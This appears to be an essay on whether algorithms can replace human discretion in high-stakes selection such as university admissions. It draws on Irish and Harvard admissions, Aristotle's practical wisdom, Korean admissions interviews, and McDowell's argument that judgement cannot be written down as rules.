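# Whether algorithms can replace human discretion in high-stakes selection decisions

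## What does it mean to hand a selection decision to an algorithm?

A selection decision is a choice of some applicants over others for a limited number of places, with serious consequences for those refused. Universities make such decisions when they admit students, employers when they hire, and research funders when they award grants. Usually people, called selectors here, read the applications and use their judgement to decide or recommend. Software already has some part in this work. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which roughly half of higher-education admissions offices were using AI tools by 2023, though "AI tools" is a loose term and doesn't necessarily mean that software was judging applicants.

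Most American colleges do not select in this sense, because they accept most of the people who apply. The colleges in the three most competitive categories of Barron's, a college guide, make up 21% of all colleges and 11% of enrolments, according to Klasik's *College Admissions* (2025). A place at one of them can matter for decades, because degrees from more selective colleges bring larger benefits, and top banks, law firms and consultancies rely heavily on Ivy League credentials when they hire. Harvard received around 35,000 applications for roughly 1,600 places in its class of 2019. It could not take everyone who would have succeeded academically, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit noted in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2020). A rejected applicant may therefore have been able to do the work.

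### Ranking by examination marks

Ireland comes close to running university admissions without selectors. School leavers sit a national examination, the Leaving Certificate, and apply through the Central Applications Office (CAO). According to the CAO's guide for applicants, a computer checks whether each applicant meets the minimum requirements for a course, converts the examination results into points, and lists everyone eligible in order of points. The universities tell the CAO how many places to offer, and offers go out from the top of the list until the places run out. Ordinary school leavers are admitted or rejected on points, though medicine adds an aptitude test and there are separate schemes for mature applicants, applicants with disabilities, and those from disadvantaged backgrounds.

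Random numbers break ties between applicants with equal points. Each applicant has one for every course choice, and the highest number wins the last place, according to University College Dublin's *Admissions* page. *CAO points 2026* (Towey, 2026) reports that there were 95,710 applicants in 2026 and that 35 degree courses filled places by lottery. Two of these courses, both in dentistry, required the maximum 625 points, so some applicants with full marks missed a place because of their random number.

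China's university entrance examination, the gaokao, works similarly but on a far larger scale. The online magazine Sixth Tone describes a process with no personal essays, in which millions of candidates are ranked within their province and then placed at the highest school on their list whose cutoff they meet.

People still exercise judgement in these systems, but they do it earlier, when they set the papers, mark the scripts and decide how many points a grade is worth. Nobody then looks at one applicant's circumstances and decides. Pure ranking is also less common than its reputation suggests. Bastedo (2025) notes in *Holistic Admissions* that nearly 60% of Australian university students enter by routes other than the country's well-known ranking score. Denmark has two parallel admission routes, one that ranks applicants by school grades and another in which faculty members choose and may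 use essays, CVs and interviews. Countries have loosened their examination systems partly because of cramming and the advantage that richer families can buy with tutoring. China and South Korea have since partly reversed this, amid complaints that nobody could see how decisions were made under the looser system.

### Holistic review

The looser system is holistic review, which means judging an application as a whole, in light of the applicant's circumstances, without a fixed formula. An admissions officer at Bryn Mawr College suggests thinking of it as "human review". Nearly all selective American colleges use some version of it.

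A lawsuit over race in admissions produced an unusually full account of how Harvard chose its classes of about 2018 and 2019. One admissions officer, called the first reader, read every application from a given high school. Harvard had forty officers, so an even split would have given each of them 875 files. A file held grades, test scores, activities, essays, recommendations and facts about the family, though some pieces could arrive late. The first reader gave six ratings: academic, extracurricular, athletic, school support (the strength of the recommendations), personal and overall. The reader used no formula for any of them, and the overall rating was not a weighted sum of the others.

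Alumni and admissions officers interviewed applicants while applications were still being read. Regional subcommittees then met for three to five days, with first readers arguing for the applicants they favoured, and the full committee of forty voted on candidates one by one. Typically more than 2,000 received the required majority, so the committee then cut the list to fit the class. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit observed that applicants with worse ratings quite often got in ahead of applicants with better ones. The college also had its own interests in whom it admitted. Recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and people on a dean's list made up mainly of donors' relatives were less than 5% of applicants but around 30% of those admitted. Race could also be a factor. Ballotpedia's *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President & Fellows of Harvard* records that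 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in 2023 and held that the programme violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

At other colleges, according to *the college application behind closed doors*, a Peterson's guide for applicants, a second reader assesses the file independently, and a third reader or a committee steps in if the two disagree. Admissions officers deal quickly with the strongest and weakest applicants and spend their time on those in the middle.

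Admissions readers also differ in what they think they are doing. Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues (2018), in *What are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review?*, asked 311 admissions officers at 174 selective colleges what "holistic review" meant to them. Half described reading the whole file, with no single item deciding the matter. Another 19% described considering the whole person, meaning character and what the applicant would bring to the campus, and 29% the whole context, meaning achievement in light of what the applicant's family and school had made possible. Eight of the officers worked at one large public university, and they split evenly between whole file and whole context. An applicant there could apparently be judged by a different idea of merit depending on who read the file.

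Discretion has also been used to discriminate. In the decades before the Second World War, Harvard, Yale and Princeton began to weigh "character" and "personality" in admissions because they were troubled by the number of Jewish students getting in on academic strength. Not being bound by a formula made it easier to admit fewer of them.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose two applicants, Ana and Ben, are competing for one remaining place. Ana has a 3.9 grade average, on the American scale that usually has a maximum of 4.0, and scored 1450 out of 1600 on the SAT, a standardised admissions test. She attended a well-resourced school and wrote a polished essay. Ben has a 3.6 average and scored 1380. His small school offered no advanced courses, and his grades fell in the year he cared for a sick parent.

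Ana leads on both numbers, so a ranking by grades and test scores puts her first however the university weights the two. A whole-file reader would also read the essays, where Ana may well gain again. A whole-context reader would want to know what a 3.6 meant at that school, in that family, in that year. Harvard's reading guidelines had a provision that fits Ben. An admissions officer could give an extracurricular rating of 5 or 6 to an applicant whose duties at home ruled out clubs and teams, and in that case the rating did not count against the applicant. A careful reader could still choose Ana after taking the illness fully into account.

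Bastedo and colleagues tested something close to this case. They gave their officers simulated files, including one from a strong applicant at an upper-middle-class school and one from an applicant at a poorer school who had good grades in the hardest courses offered there, but less advanced coursework and lower test scores. Officers who held the whole-context view were more likely to admit the applicant from the poorer school when they also had detailed information about the school. The researchers assigned that information at random but could not assign the officers' beliefs, so some other difference between the officers may explain part of the result. Still, the result suggests that how an applicant fares can depend on which officer reads the file and what that officer knows about the school.

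### Rules, standards and discretion

Discretion is authority to decide a case by one's own judgement where the rules do not settle it. Lawyers distinguish between rules, which leave less discretion, and standards, which leave more. A rule attaches a definite result to specified facts (Bodansky, 2003, *Rules and Standards in International Law*). "Reject anyone with an average below 3.5" is a rule. Ana and Ben both pass it, and a clerk who knew nothing about education could apply it. "Admit applicants whose record is outstanding in context" is a standard, because the person applying it has to work out which facts matter and what follows from them.

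Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that people decide what a rule requires before cases arrive, but decide what a standard requires when they apply it. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to apply. Rules also give the wrong result for some people near the cutoff. If the minimum rises to 3.7, Ben is excluded, while someone who earned a 3.7 in easy courses still qualifies.

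Kaplow also separates this question from how simple or complicated a law is. The distinction matters for algorithms because a scoring system with four hundred inputs is still a rule if its designers settled everything in advance, even though it may look more like judgement than a single cutoff does.

Real procedures mix rules and standards. Harvard reserved the top athletic rating for recruited varsity athletes, which is nearly a rule, and the top extracurricular rating for "truly unusual achievement", which is a standard.

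### Three kinds of algorithm

The simplest algorithm for selection is a fixed formula. People choose the inputs and the weights, and a computer combines them in the same way for everyone, which is known as mechanical combination. Irish points work like this. A university could equally use

score = 0.6 × (grade average ÷ 4) + 0.4 × (test score ÷ 1600)

and Ana would get about 0.948 and Ben 0.885. If the university thought this unfair to applicants like Ben, it could add 0.07 for anyone whose school offers no advanced courses, and Ben would move ahead with 0.955. So a formula can allow for context, provided that somebody thought of that piece of context beforehand and the application form records it.

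Developers can train a model on past cases instead of someone choosing its weights by hand. They collect old applications together with an outcome they want to predict, called the target, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model until its outputs track that outcome. Lee and colleagues describe a model at a highly selective American university that used earlier decisions to estimate how likely an applicant was to be admitted. GRADE, a system for doctoral admissions at the University of Texas at Austin, had a similar target. Danish researchers have instead predicted who would finish the degree. Ben might do well on one target and badly on the other. His score also depends on what the data contain. The model that Lee and colleagues describe did not cover essays, recommendation letters or contextual background, where a reader would learn about the sick parent.

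A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, first to predict the next words and then, usually, to follow instructions. An admissions office could give it Ben's essay, his counsellor's letter and a page of guidance, and get back a rating with written reasons. Nobody would first have to turn "cared for a sick parent" into a number. The guidance could even be a verbal standard, "outstanding in context", which a fixed formula cannot take as an instruction. But the model could give a fluent answer without applying the standard well.

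### Four degrees of replacement

How much human discretion an algorithm displaces depends more on how people use its output than on how sophisticated it is. In the mildest use, the algorithm only sets the order in which selectors read the files, and they still read every file and make every decision. Even so, the order can do some harm, because selectors may be tired or the class nearly full by the time they reach a later file.

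At the next level up, the algorithm serves as a decision aid, scoring applications alongside a human. Officers at the university in the study by Lee and colleagues saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application. They could use it to decide what to read first, so the tool also did some sorting, but no score advanced or eliminated anyone by itself. Virginia Tech's pairing of human essay readers with an AI-supported scorer is another example.

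An algorithm might also admit or reject the clear cases and leave the rest to people. This seems like a modest extension of what officers already do with the extremes, and it would save a lot of reading, but someone has to decide in advance what makes a case clear. On grades and test scores alone, Ben could look like a clear rejection at a very competitive college, and no one would open his file to find out why his grades fell.

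Last, an algorithm can decide everything from the completed application to the offer. Ireland's algorithm already comes very close to this for most school leavers, though it is about as simple as an algorithm can be. The language model can process far more of Ben's file, but it might be used only for sorting.

### "Can" and "should"

Whether an algorithm can replace selectors depends on whether it would decide as well as they do, which is a separate question from whether it would be right to let it. Even the first question is hard to answer without choosing a standard, because matching past committees, predicting grades and putting together a good class are different achievements. Lee and colleagues point out that admissions has no single correct answer to check against.

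The answer to whether an algorithm can replace human discretion may differ from the answer to whether it should. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, opens with a student who is proud of a creative essay written for a standardised test. The essay gets a perfect score, but the student is then disappointed to learn that a computer graded it. Suppose a good human marker would have given exactly the same score. The computer can then replace the marker, at least for this essay, but the student is still disappointed, presumably because they wanted a person to read it. Greater accuracy would not address this complaint, though one may think it too slight to outweigh cheaper and more consistent marking.

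The Irish lottery for college places is the opposite case, because a random number carries no information about who will make the better dentist. A conscientious reader could hardly do worse and might do somewhat better. James Lawless, the minister responsible for higher education, still defended it. In Sherlock (2025), *Random selection for college courses is 'least worst' system, says minister*, Lawless calls the lottery fair and says that the unfair thing would be "some kind of human intervention to nudge one student above another". He therefore thinks the lottery should replace human discretion, even though it does not assess applicants. Harrison Rossiter McGuire, the president of the Irish Second-Level Students' Union, called the same lottery "deeply unfair" in August 2026, saying that it devalues the student's work. The two disagree about what applicants deserve, so measuring how well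 the lottery picks dentists would not settle their disagreement.

The EU's AI Act treats AI for university admissions as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight. Bastedo sees a trade-off between transparency and predictive accuracy, because the complex models that may predict best are also the hardest to explain to rejected applicants.

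## What does practical wisdom ask of someone who selects?

Selectors have discretion whenever the rules leave a case to them, and they can use it well or badly. Philosophers trying to explain the difference often start with Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. Aristotle credits the good judge with *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom, which is the settled ability to see what should be done in a particular situation and to do it for good ends.

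### Knowledge, craft and practical wisdom

In Book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle separates practical wisdom from scientific knowledge and from craft. Scientific knowledge (VI.3) is about things that could not be otherwise, and a teacher can pass it on by proof. Nobody deliberates about whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Selectors deliberate because the place could go to Ana or to Ben, and no proof settles which.

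Craft (VI.4) also deals with things that could be otherwise, but its purpose is a product, such as a statue or a house, while the purpose of action is to act well (VI.5). Aristotle tells the two apart by considering deliberate mistakes. A potter who spoils a pot on purpose, perhaps to show an apprentice what goes wrong, is a better potter than one who spoils it by accident. But an admissions officer who knowingly turns down the better applicant is no wiser than one who does it by mistake, and is probably worse.

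Selection involves both making and acting. We could judge a college's incoming class as we judge a pot, by looking at it. If nothing else mattered, any method that produced the same class would be equally good, whether a committee or a computer used it. Aristotle would also want to know how the selector made the choice, and for what purpose.

For Aristotle, practical wisdom in the full sense is about living well as a whole, and his example of someone who has it is the statesman Pericles. But he allows that people can be wise in some particular respect (VI.5), and he treats political wisdom as the same state of mind applied to the city (VI.8). Although he was not writing about admissions, his account seems to extend to choosing among strangers on behalf of an institution.

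Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for your health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome (VI.7). Likewise, an officer who believes in judging applicants in context but doesn't know which schools lack advanced courses will be of little use to Ben. This kind of knowledge comes with time, which is why Aristotle thinks young people can be mathematicians but not practically wise (VI.8). He advises listening to experienced people even when they can't prove what they say, "because experience has given them an eye" (VI.11).

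### Reading Ben's file well

Aristotle's chapters on practical wisdom suggest that a good selector would have good ends, notice what matters, weigh it properly, reach a decision and be able to answer for it, though he gives no checklist for selectors.

Ends come first because without good ones the other abilities can do harm. Aristotle calls the ability to hit whatever target one has set "cleverness" (VI.12). It is admirable if the target is good and mere smartness if it is bad, so he concludes that it is "impossible to be practically wise without being good". The officials who used "character" to keep down the number of Jewish students at Harvard, Yale and Princeton may have been very clever in pursuing a bad end. An admissions officer who aims to raise the college's average test score can reject Ben within seconds, and would be right to given that aim, but an officer who wants to find the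 students who would make the most of the place has to keep reading his application.

The officer must next be able to see which facts are relevant. Aristotle compares this to seeing that the figure in front of you is a triangle (VI.8). Ben's transcript shows a dip in one year, and his counsellor's letter mentions a sick parent. The officer has to connect the two. The officer also has to notice what is missing, since a transcript without advanced courses looks the same whether Ben avoided them or his school never offered them. This takes attention, which is scarce. With 875 files each, Harvard's officers would have needed nearly 300 hours to give every file twenty minutes. A policy brief by Bastedo on selective American colleges reports that many applications never get a full holistic read.

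Aristotle calls this weighing deliberation, and he thinks people should do it slowly (VI.9). It can go wrong in the general claim or in the particular one (VI.8). The officer might reason that a dip caused by caring for a relative is weak evidence about ability, that Ben's dip had this cause, and so that it should not count much against him. The general claim could be false if, for instance, the missed year left gaps that Ben never filled. The particular claim could be false if his grades began to fall before his parent became ill. Aristotle adds that reaching the right answer by a false step is not good deliberation, so an officer who admits Ben after misreading the letter and thinking that Ben himself had been ill has been lucky, even if admitting him was right.

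Then someone has to choose. Aristotle distinguishes understanding, which "only judges", from practical wisdom, which "issues commands" (VI.10). A reader who writes a perceptive summary of Ben's circumstances and passes the file on without a recommendation has shown understanding, but has not chosen which of the two applicants should get the one place. Aristotle's distinction roughly matches the one between a decision aid and a system that admits or rejects applicants.

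Book VI gives the least support to the requirement that a selector answer for the decision. Aristotle says that action originates in a human being, through choice (VI.2), and his demand for sound reasoning implies that a good selector has reasons to give. The idea that the selector owes those reasons to a committee, or to Ben, is more modern.

### The lead ruler

Aristotle's account of equity, in V.10, comes closest to the everyday problem of an admissions office, which has rules and keeps meeting people they do not fit. Laws have to be general, but cases vary so much that no general statement is right for some of them, even if the lawmaker made no mistake. Aristotle describes equity as "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality", and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used for mouldings, which bent to the shape of the stone.

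Suppose the college does set its minimum average at 3.7, which rules Ben out. An equitable officer would ask what the rule is for. If it exists to screen out people who could not do the work, and Ben's other years suggest he could, letting him through serves that purpose better than applying the rule.

This is narrower than a licence to ignore rules. Aristotle's equitable judge supplies what the lawmaker would have said if present, so the correction has to serve the lawmaker's purpose, not the judge's own. Aristotle also describes equity as a trait of character. The equitable person tends to take less than their share even with the law on their side, which is some protection against bending the rules for one's own benefit.

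A correction can also become a rule. Harvard's provision for applicants whose duties at home kept them from joining clubs presumably began when somebody noticed that the ordinary ratings treated them badly. Once it was in the guidelines, an officer could apply it without special insight. The philosopher John McDowell has argued that rules cannot completely capture good judgement.

### One ability or several?

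Modern followers of Aristotle have tried to define the parts of practical wisdom precisely enough for psychologists to study them. *Why Practical Wisdom Cannot be Eliminated* (De Caro, Navarini and Vaccarezza, 2024) describes a model by Darnell, Kristjánsson and colleagues that has four functions. A person with practical wisdom sees which features of a situation matter ethically (the constitutive function) and can fit together the different goods at stake (the integrative function). They have at least a rough idea of what a good life contains and where each good belongs in it (the blueprint). They can also bring their emotions into line with their judgement, which is easy to overlook in admissions. Ben's story is moving, and an officer who has just read it may need to ask whether Ana had troubles she chose not to write about.

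The philosopher Christian Miller doubts that practical wisdom is a single trait. In *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom* (Miller, 2021), he uses honesty as a case study and ends by taking seriously the view that practical wisdom does not exist. De Caro and colleagues report that he counted seven functions that Aristotelians had assigned to it, including setting ends, finding means, handling conflicts and perceiving what matters, and later added two more. Miller asks why one trait should perform such different functions, why these belong on the list, and what would be left of a virtue like honesty if practical wisdom took over so much of its role. He still accepts the phrase as a convenient label.

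Kristjánsson and Fowers reply by comparing practical wisdom to the decathlon, which consists of ten events but requires an athlete to be good at the combination. This seems to establish less than they need, because Miller can agree that the combination is worth having and still deny that a single trait produces it. De Caro and colleagues instead treat practical wisdom as one expertise that shows up as courage in one setting and honesty in another. They compare it to the expertise of a wine critic, who needs to identify wines and their flavours in order to judge their quality. A list of those abilities would leave out the judgement.

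If Miller is right, a university can take the abilities one at a time and ask who or what performs each best. A program might be better at noticing that a dip in grades coincides with a family illness, while a person might be better at deciding how much that should count. If practical wisdom is a single expertise, dividing the work this way could lose something, because what a reader notices in Ben's file depends on what the reader already cares about. De Caro and colleagues also deny that anyone can measure practical wisdom, though they think we can judge one person to be wiser than another. If they are right, a university could not test whether its officers have it.

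### Professors and admissions officers in South Korea

The best recent evidence on how selectors use their discretion comes from *Admissions Officers as Street-Level Bureaucrats*, for which Byun and Bastedo (2025) interviewed 25 admissions officers and 26 professors who evaluate applicants at 14 of South Korea's most selective universities. The term "street-level bureaucrats" comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who used it for public workers who apply a policy to individuals and partly make the policy as they do so, such as a police officer who decides whether to let a speeding driver off with a warning.

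South Korea introduced holistic admissions in 2007 because of complaints about its national entrance examination. Professors make up 87% of the people who evaluate applicants, and full-time admissions officers are supposed to train them and keep them to the guidelines. Much of the conflict between the two groups is about "exam schools", which choose their pupils by grades and entrance tests, charge fees and draw heavily from richer families. These schools send 15% to 30% of each class to the country's top three universities, compared with about 2% at other schools.

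The officers wanted to judge applicants by what they had done with the opportunities they had. One said that a biology applicant who skipped the hardest biology course was completely different from one whose school did not offer it. Most of the professors also wanted to take the school into account, but in favour of pupils at exam schools. They thought class rank was unfair to these pupils, who had to compete with exceptionally strong classmates. Ranks run from 1, the best, to 9, and one professor with more than ten years in admissions treated a 3 from an exam school as roughly a 1 from elsewhere. Officers had explicitly asked professors not to do this.

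Both groups were using the lead ruler. Each saw that a general measure, class rank, misdescribed some of the people it covered, and each corrected it. In a Korean version of our example, the officers' correction would help Ben and the professors' would help Ana. Aristotle's test supports the officers here, since the government had introduced holistic review to look beyond test performance and the universities' guidelines had the same aim. This depends on the lawmakers' purpose being fairly clear, and a professor could still reply that the purpose is bad.

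Experience had taught the professors to recognise promise, but mainly in people like themselves. Many had gone to exam schools or had children there. One had criticised his colleagues' bias until his son scored 99 out of 100 in a subject and still received a rank of 4, and then he no longer knew what to think. About a third of the professors disagreed with the majority, and those who did not favour exam schools tended to come from poorer schools or families. One professor said that "what is considered fair differs from person to person".

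The people with authority were not those most willing to use it carefully. The officers were often on short contracts, and their universities could lose government money if they departed from published criteria. One officer read an essay by an applicant who seemed very bright and eager to learn, but couldn't give a high score because the applicant's teachers had written a thin record. The professors risked little more than not being asked back, which some would have welcomed. One engineering professor scored women more generously on "personal character" to correct the imbalance in his department, and told the officers to fire him if they liked. Another said he followed the guidelines when reading for other departments but chose the students he wanted when reading for his own. That could be expertise, since he knows his own field best, or self-interest, and he may not be able to tell which.

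The universities do have safeguards. At least two people evaluate each applicant, and a large gap between their scores triggers another look. Most officers therefore denied that the professors' private standards affected who got in. Some professors were less sure, and one explained that you have to know how large a gap will be flagged, which is cleverness in Aristotle's sense. Byun and Bastedo found many of their interviewees through personal contacts and do not claim that the sample is representative. Interviews also record only what people say they do, so we cannot know from the study how many decisions would have gone differently.

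Selectors outside Korea disagree in this way too. In *Competing conceptions of fair admission and their implications*, Boliver and Powell (2023) found that selectors at 17 English universities mostly thought places should go to the best-qualified applicants whatever their background, though they had some sympathy for taking background into account. American admissions officers are divided between considering the whole file and considering the applicant's whole context. Some of these selectors may well have the right ends, but applicants have no say in which of them reads their file.

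### When can selectors trust their experience?

Aristotle's confidence in experienced people also needs checking. Bowman and Bastedo (2018), in *What Role May Admissions Office Diversity and Practices Play in Equitable Decisions?*, compared how American admissions officers judged simulated applications. According to a summary in CIC's *Digest No. 05* (2018), longer-serving officers were less inclined to admit applicants from poorer backgrounds, as were officers who worked at the college they had attended. The experienced officers may have learnt something true about who copes, but they may also have come to see their college's usual practice as good judgement.

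The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when experience produces real skill. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in human judgement, and Klein had spent his studying people like fire commanders, who are often right without being able to explain why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and that the person must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

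Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it. At first they could not say how, but researchers took them through particular cases and identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick babies and had soon found out which ones had infections. Their skill is very close to Aristotle's experienced eye, and the two conditions explain where it comes from.

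Kahneman had a less happy experience as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, yet the feeling persisted. He and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, for experts as well as beginners.

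Admissions officers get poor feedback on their decisions. Students take years to graduate, and by then the officer has read thousands of other files and may have changed jobs. An officer who does hear that a student struggled won't easily find out whether the cause was visible in the application. Rejected applicants go elsewhere, and Harvard rejects well over nine in ten. Suppose an officer believes that anyone who had a bad year at school will fail at university, so she turns down everyone like Ben. She will never see one of them graduate, so even twenty years of experience won't correct her belief.

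The feedback that selectors get can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he was spreading the disease himself. A place at a selective college improves a student's prospects, so the later success of those admitted will seem to confirm the choice almost whoever the college picks. Something similar may affect a retired professor of English whom Byun and Bastedo interviewed. The students who impressed him in class always seemed to come from exam schools, and he concluded that he should select more of them. But he was comparing students who had all been admitted, and some of those he noticed may have had a head start.

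Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists college admissions officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly. They also point out that expertise is usually patchy. An officer may be very good at telling from a transcript what a school offers, because a call to the school will soon confirm or correct that judgment, but poor at forecasting which applicants will flourish in four years' time.

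The two conditions apply to judgements that events can prove right or wrong, but not all of a selector's decisions are of this kind. For example, an officer may have to decide whether the year Ben spent looking after a parent should count in his favour or merely not count against him. The answer depends on what the college ought to value, and nothing that happens to Ben afterwards will settle it. The lack of feedback therefore does not show that officers are bad at this part of the job. But it does mean that years of reading files will not make them good at it unless they also have to defend their views to people who disagree, as Harvard's first readers did in committee.

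### Does poor practice refute the ideal?

A defender of practical wisdom can accept nearly all of this. Aristotle never thought practical wisdom was common, and he describes what a good judge does. Selectors who favour people like themselves or trust untested hunches fall short of that description. We can call them biased or overconfident only because we have some idea of what good judgment is.

Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, distinguish two views of wisdom. Many philosophers treat it as an ideal that nobody reaches but that people do better by trying to approach. Many psychologists treat it as a set of abilities that people have to different degrees and can improve. Karlan and Allen take the second view and stress, among other abilities, awareness of one's own limits. A selector can have this awareness even where feedback is poor. The officer who distrusts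 bad years at school could notice that she has never seen her belief tested, and become less confident in it.

The reply works as a defence of the ideal, but it is a much weaker argument for leaving decisions with people. Triantari and Tzimas (2026), in *The Limits of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, hold that practical wisdom is the measure of sound judgement in running schools and universities, and that computer models should support human judgement, not replace it. The second claim follows from the first only if the people deciding have a fair amount of practical wisdom, or would acquire it. A university considering an algorithm has to compare it with the officers it employs and the time they actually have for each file. It can hold both to the same standard and fault either for missing the sick parent.

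A college can also try to make its officers better. Byun and Bastedo suggest hiring more full-time officers, or having professors read for related departments, where they have less to gain than in their own. Giving officers the feedback they lack is harder. A college could follow the later careers of some of the people it turned down, but they will have studied somewhere else, so Ben's record there would be only a rough guide to how he would have done at the college that refused him.

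## Can good judgement be written down as rules?

A college that distrusts its officers' experience could instead ask its best officer how she decides, write her answers down as rules, and have everyone apply them. This is codification, which means stating what good judgement requires as rules that people could apply without further judgement. If it worked, selectors would only need to follow the rules carefully, which a computer can do well. Many philosophers think it cannot work, because no set of rules captures what a good judge would decide in every case. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, calls this the uncodifiability thesis and defends it. The best-known argument for it is an older one by John McDowell.

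### McDowell's argument

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that kindness involves a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which he compares to perception. We can rely on a kind person to act kindly when the situation calls for it, and she does so because she notices that it does, not out of blind habit. Her sensitivity has to cover more than people's feelings, because a plan will sometimes upset one person when another has a right to it, and she must be able to tell when the right matters more. McDowell concludes that kindness and fairness belong to a single sensitivity. An officer who is moved by Ben's story can judge it well only if she also sees what she owes to Ana.

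If a good judge knows something, it is natural to ask for a statement of what she knows. On the picture that McDowell rejects, she knows general principles and deduces each verdict from them:

- Major premise: a fall in grades that results from caring for a sick relative should not count against an applicant.
- Minor premise: Ben's grades fell because he was caring for a sick relative.
- Conclusion: the fall should not count against Ben.

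Here the major premise contains all the wisdom, so anyone who can establish the facts can reach the conclusion. If the officer's whole outlook consisted of premises like this one, the college could write them down as rules.

McDowell thinks that no reasonably adult outlook fits this picture. We will meet cases where following the code mechanically seems wrong to us, however carefully we draw it up. This can happen even if we haven't changed our minds, because the code never fully expressed what we thought. McDowell offers little direct proof of this. He cites Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and expects unprejudiced readers to agree. He spends most of his effort removing a reason for disagreeing.

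That reason concerns consistency. Suppose an officer overlooks Ben's bad year but not another applicant's. Unless she is being arbitrary, it seems she must be applying some principle that separates the two cases, even if she can't state it. McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, but after 1000 he writes 1004 and 1008, sincerely believing that he is carrying on as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted both our understanding of the instruction and his. A more explicit formula would not guarantee that he continued as we expect, since he could understand that differently too.

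McDowell accepts that we are still right to expect people to write 1002, and he asks what our confidence rests on. He borrows an answer from the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who says that people share a sense of what is similar to what, along with many other interests and reactions. If even arithmetic depends on this, an officer without a formula may still be treating like cases alike. People who share her outlook could recognise that she is doing so, although none of them could define what makes the cases alike.

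She can also argue with a colleague who doesn't see it, by describing the file in a different light or explaining why the college looks at context in the first place. Such arguments fall short of proof, but McDowell counts them as appeals to reason. In *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, Wallace (1991) describes a driver who does well to stop on her way home and push a stranger's car out of a snow bank, but would do wrong to stop if she were taking a badly injured friend to hospital. We expect her to be able to say what makes the difference, even if she has no principle that covers every other case. Likewise, an officer who forgives one bad year and not another owes her colleagues an explanation.

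McDowell replaces rules with the ability to see which fact matters most in the case at hand. An officer could base her decision on Ben's illness at home, his school's lack of advanced courses or Ana's better record. McDowell thinks nobody could draw up a fixed ranking of these concerns for her to follow before meeting the cases.

### A rule for Ben's bad year

The claim is easier to assess if we try to write such a code. Suppose Ben's yearly averages were 3.8, 3.8 and 3.2, which gives him his overall 3.6. The college's first draft reads: "If an applicant's grades fell in a year spent caring for a sick relative, leave that year out." This rule raises Ben's average to 3.8, just behind Ana's 3.9.

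Then Cara applies. She also spent a year caring for a parent, but she earned 3.7 every year. The rule doesn't help her, so Ben ranks above her even though her grades held up during her year of care and his fell. That seems wrong. The college could instead add a fixed bonus for a year of care, whether or not the applicant's grades fell, and Cara would stay ahead of Ben.

The next applicant, Dev, wants to study engineering but missed most of calculus during his year as a carer. A bonus will not teach him calculus, so the college withholds it when the missed work is essential to the course, and then has to make an exception for applicants who have since caught up. Another applicant looked after her younger brothers while her mother worked nights, but nobody was ill. A third could not concentrate on school because her father was dying, although nurses did all the caring. The college can keep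 extending its list, or it can write "serious disruption at home" to cover all these cases. Somebody will then have to decide what is serious, so the college will have replaced its rule with a standard.

Each draft failed in the way McDowell predicts. But the college fixed most of the failures with one sentence each, and he says much less about that. All of these cases could be put into words, but nobody had thought of them in time. The failures are therefore evidence of limited foresight, and not yet evidence about the limits of rules. A defender of the uncodifiability thesis has to explain why the exceptions would never run out.

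### Why exceptions keep coming

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, thinks that how a fact counts depends on the other facts around it. In an example of Dancy's that Nate Jackson (2016) discusses in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if we learn that the book is stolen. In another of Dancy's examples, wanting a job badly may count for a candidate in one case and against her in another. Ana's polished essay could likewise count for her if she wrote it and against her if a paid consultant did.

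This is a problem for any formula that gives each item a fixed weight, because polish would then have to help every applicant or harm every applicant. It is less of a problem for rules in general, since a rule can count polish in an applicant's favour unless a consultant wrote the essay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), critics of particularism have argued more generally that a reason may count in favour in one case and against in another, in ways that we can still write down. Dancy replies that any principles we found would be "cosmic accidents". Perhaps they would, but a college could still use them if they worked.

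The philosopher Brad Hooker doubts that the job example shows the same reason counting for a candidate in one case and against her in another. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, points out that an eager candidate may be someone who will be happy and work hard, or someone so bad at the job that nobody else will have her. In both cases the employer's reason for choosing a candidate is that she would do the job well. Her eagerness is only evidence of whether she would, and it can count for or against her. Much of an admissions file is evidence of this sort, so Hooker's reply defends a principle such as "prefer applicants who would make the most of the place". But the college cannot apply that principle directly. It has to write its rules about essays, grades and letters, and what these indicate does vary from one applicant to another.

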